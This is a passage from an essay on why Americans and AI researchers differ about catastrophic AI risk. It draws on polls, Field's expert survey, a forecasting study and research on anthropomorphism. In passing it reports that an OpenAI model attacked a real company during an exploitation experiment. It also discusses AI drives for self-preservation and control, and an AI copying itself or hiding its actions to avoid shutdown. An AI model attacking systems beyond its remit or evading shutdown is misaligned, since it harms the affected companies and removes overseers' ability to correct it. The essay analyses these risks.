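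American opinion had already turned against AI before the attack. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June, two weeks before the attack. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, no higher than in 2023. The large rise, from 38%, came between 2022 and 2023. Some of the later hostility was towards local data centres. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) cites Change Research polls in which support for building a data centre locally fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026.

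People could also draw different lessons from the attack. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had told its model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so in a sense the model did what OpenAI asked, but it attacked a real company. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to describing this as an AI "going rogue" because that blames the model for an experiment its makers got wrong. Someone who agreed with him might have thought less of OpenAI without being more impressed by its AI.

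A question about autonomous AI, asked in the same words before and after July, could show whether the attack had any effect. Without one, the best conclusion is that Americans were already worried and their general view of AI hardly changed.

### Why AI researchers disagree

Experts disagree far more than one might infer from these polls. *P(doom)* is shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky).

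In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field e-mailed a survey to 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked in machine learning, and 111 answered, most of them academics. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from earlier interviews with researchers, including these six:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
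| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

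The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, since the two shares add up to 120%. These views are compatible, just as an engineer can take the risk of fire seriously and still think that a newspaper has exaggerated it.

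The experts' answers tended to reflect one of two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and thought the risks were overstated. Others expected it to act as an agent with its own drives and thought researchers should worry.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had *heard* of it, but the results don't support this.) Field also asked about scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Of those who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

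Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of experts who think an off switch solves the problem, but the evidence is weak. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

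It is also unclear whether worry about AI or knowledge of AI safety came first. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and those who work in the field know its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme in the field, which also supported the survey. A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence".

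Field also tested the effect of new information. Participants rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts. Three were about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect a clear explanation by a leading researcher to raise concern more. But the test was weak, because participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text.

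The experts' explanations varied more than the two outlooks suggest. When asked about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that current methods do not lead to general AI at all. Another thought the real problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third was more worried about gradual damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. One complained of people who expect AI to become conscious and turn on humanity "like many movies". Others criticized the texts for extending a line on a graph without accounting for what might stop it. On the other side, one expert said the biggest misconception was that people could turn off a badly behaved AI. Field published only a selection of these answers, so we don't know how common each view was.

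Larger surveys confirm that many researchers see a serious risk. Field cites one by AI Impacts, published in 2024, in which about 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss it over weeks, and published the results in 2024. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

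Over about eight weeks, the two sides discussed each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found about such events would be expected to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the longer term. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So the sceptics didn't think AI was bound to remain a harmless tool. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon things would go wrong and how badly.

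These results count against the idea that sceptics don't know the arguments or can't imagine a machine more powerful than people. The sceptics had heard the arguments at length, and they thought AI was quite likely to cause severe harm in the long run.

### Does seeing AI as human make people more afraid?

If anthropomorphism makes people complacent, we would expect those who think of AI as more human to worry about it less. None of the polls described here measured both how human people think AI is and how much they worry about it, but some provide indirect evidence.

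In the earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent users also attribute more consciousness to language models. People who see more of a mind in AI may therefore fear it more, but the two surveys questioned different people, and frequent users differ from others in many ways. For example, they have seen more of what AI can do, which might worry them whether or not they think it is conscious.

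Experiments suggest that how people react to a humanlike machine depends on which human qualities they see in it. In a 2012 study by Gray and Wegner, people read about different computers and were more unnerved by a computer that could feel than by one that could plan and act by itself. In 2014, Adam Waytz and his colleagues found that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a human voice.

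So giving a machine human qualities can make it seem either creepier or more trustworthy. Neither experiment asked about catastrophe, and someone can find a machine unnerving without expecting it to hurt anyone. Still, the results make it doubtful that humanising AI pushes everyone towards complacency.

Field's experts were more worried if they expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Their belief that AIs may have their own welfare had little to do with how they rated the risks. The public's fear of AI doesn't seem to come from a belief that it has feelings either. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, the suffering of AI itself worried people the least of 16 issues.

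The worried experts' expectation that AIs would have drives doesn't show that they were anthropomorphizing. Some people picture a film villain, and Pinker's objection that people project a human wish for dominance onto AIs would apply to them. Others expect self-preservation because of instrumental convergence. Both groups would have agreed with Field's statement. Similarly, the experts who called future AIs "tools" could have been relying on a stereotype of machines or correctly predicting that companies will choose to build tools.

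Changes in opinion over time are also hard to explain by anthropomorphism. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that from 2023 to 2026, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

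People may have begun to follow their own side in politics, now that President Trump opposes slowing AI down. That is a simpler explanation than liberals changing their minds about how human AI is while conservatives didn't, which would be strange. Politics doesn't explain everything, though. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political views on overall concern, and its whole statistical model explained only 8% of the differences in how much people worry about AI.

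### Other reasons for low concern

People who think very capable AI is a long way off have a reason to worry less about it today. In Field's survey, published in early 2025, 42% of the experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Forecasters had underestimated several kinds of AI progress, so some of these experts may have been wrong about the timing. But they could have misjudged the speed of research and still had an accurate idea of what a superintelligence would be like.

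Money might also influence people who build AI. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed somewhat more than academics that catastrophic risks were overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5), but agreed less that safety work wastes time. These differences mean little because the industry figures probably represent fewer than 20 people. In a YouGov survey, 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans.

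Heads of AI companies have acknowledged the danger of a technology they profit from. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI at full speed. By September 2026 all three were calling for the industry to pace itself. Commercial interest may explain why someone keeps building a dangerous technology better than it explains what they believe about the danger. It could even encourage a company to exaggerate the danger, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Safety researchers also have an interest, because their work matters more if the danger is real.

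After the Hugging Face attack, Klingebiel thought that AI companies benefit when they present a model as "almost living", and that journalists in a hurry repeat the story. Someone who distrusts the companies could reasonably discount their warnings as advertising. But distrust can also increase fear, since careless or dishonest people seem more likely to build something dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both.

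Another explanation is that people can't feel the difference between a large disaster and an enormous one. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on bias describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in pools of oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to the deaths of eight billion much as they do to the deaths of a few thousand, they may give extinction no more priority than an ordinary accident.

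This could help explain why so many voters who expect extinction don't put AI among their top issues. It explains that gap better than anthropomorphism does, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone hasn't underrated what it can do. It would also apply to dangers with no mind behind them. More than half of the young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet green parties have not gained support to match. However, the bird experiment measured what people would pay, so it gives no reason to think they underestimate how *likely* a disaster is.

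### When scepticism isn't a bias

Two careful people can give wildly different estimates without either of them making a psychological error. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires four things. Someone has to build an AI far more capable than people, its aims have to conflict with ours, the safeguards have to fail, and the AI has to win the resulting struggle. If a person thinks that each step has a 67% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is

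0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.20, or 20%

For someone who gives each step 19%, it is

0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

These estimates almost exactly match those of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, although the groups may not have reasoned this way. The second person's figure for each step is about three and a half times lower, the sort of difference one would expect on questions that nobody can yet test. The differences multiply, so the final estimates are about 150 times apart.

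The calculation can mislead in both directions. A sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and overlooking other ways it might happen. A worried person can make the event look too likely by leaving out a step, as Yudkowsky complained his own allies did.

Critics who call one of these people biased need to show which step in that person's reasoning is wrong. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, but climate scientists can check their models against a century of measurements, and nobody has measurements of a superintelligence. Not knowing a subject's technical terms isn't enough to discredit someone's opinion about it. People who reject astrology are right, though most of them couldn't define its terms.

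Some sceptics make mistakes. An expert who says that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, for example, should explain what would happen if the AI had copied itself elsewhere or hidden what it was doing. But expecting current methods to stall is a prediction about machine learning, and evidence from the field will show whether it is right.
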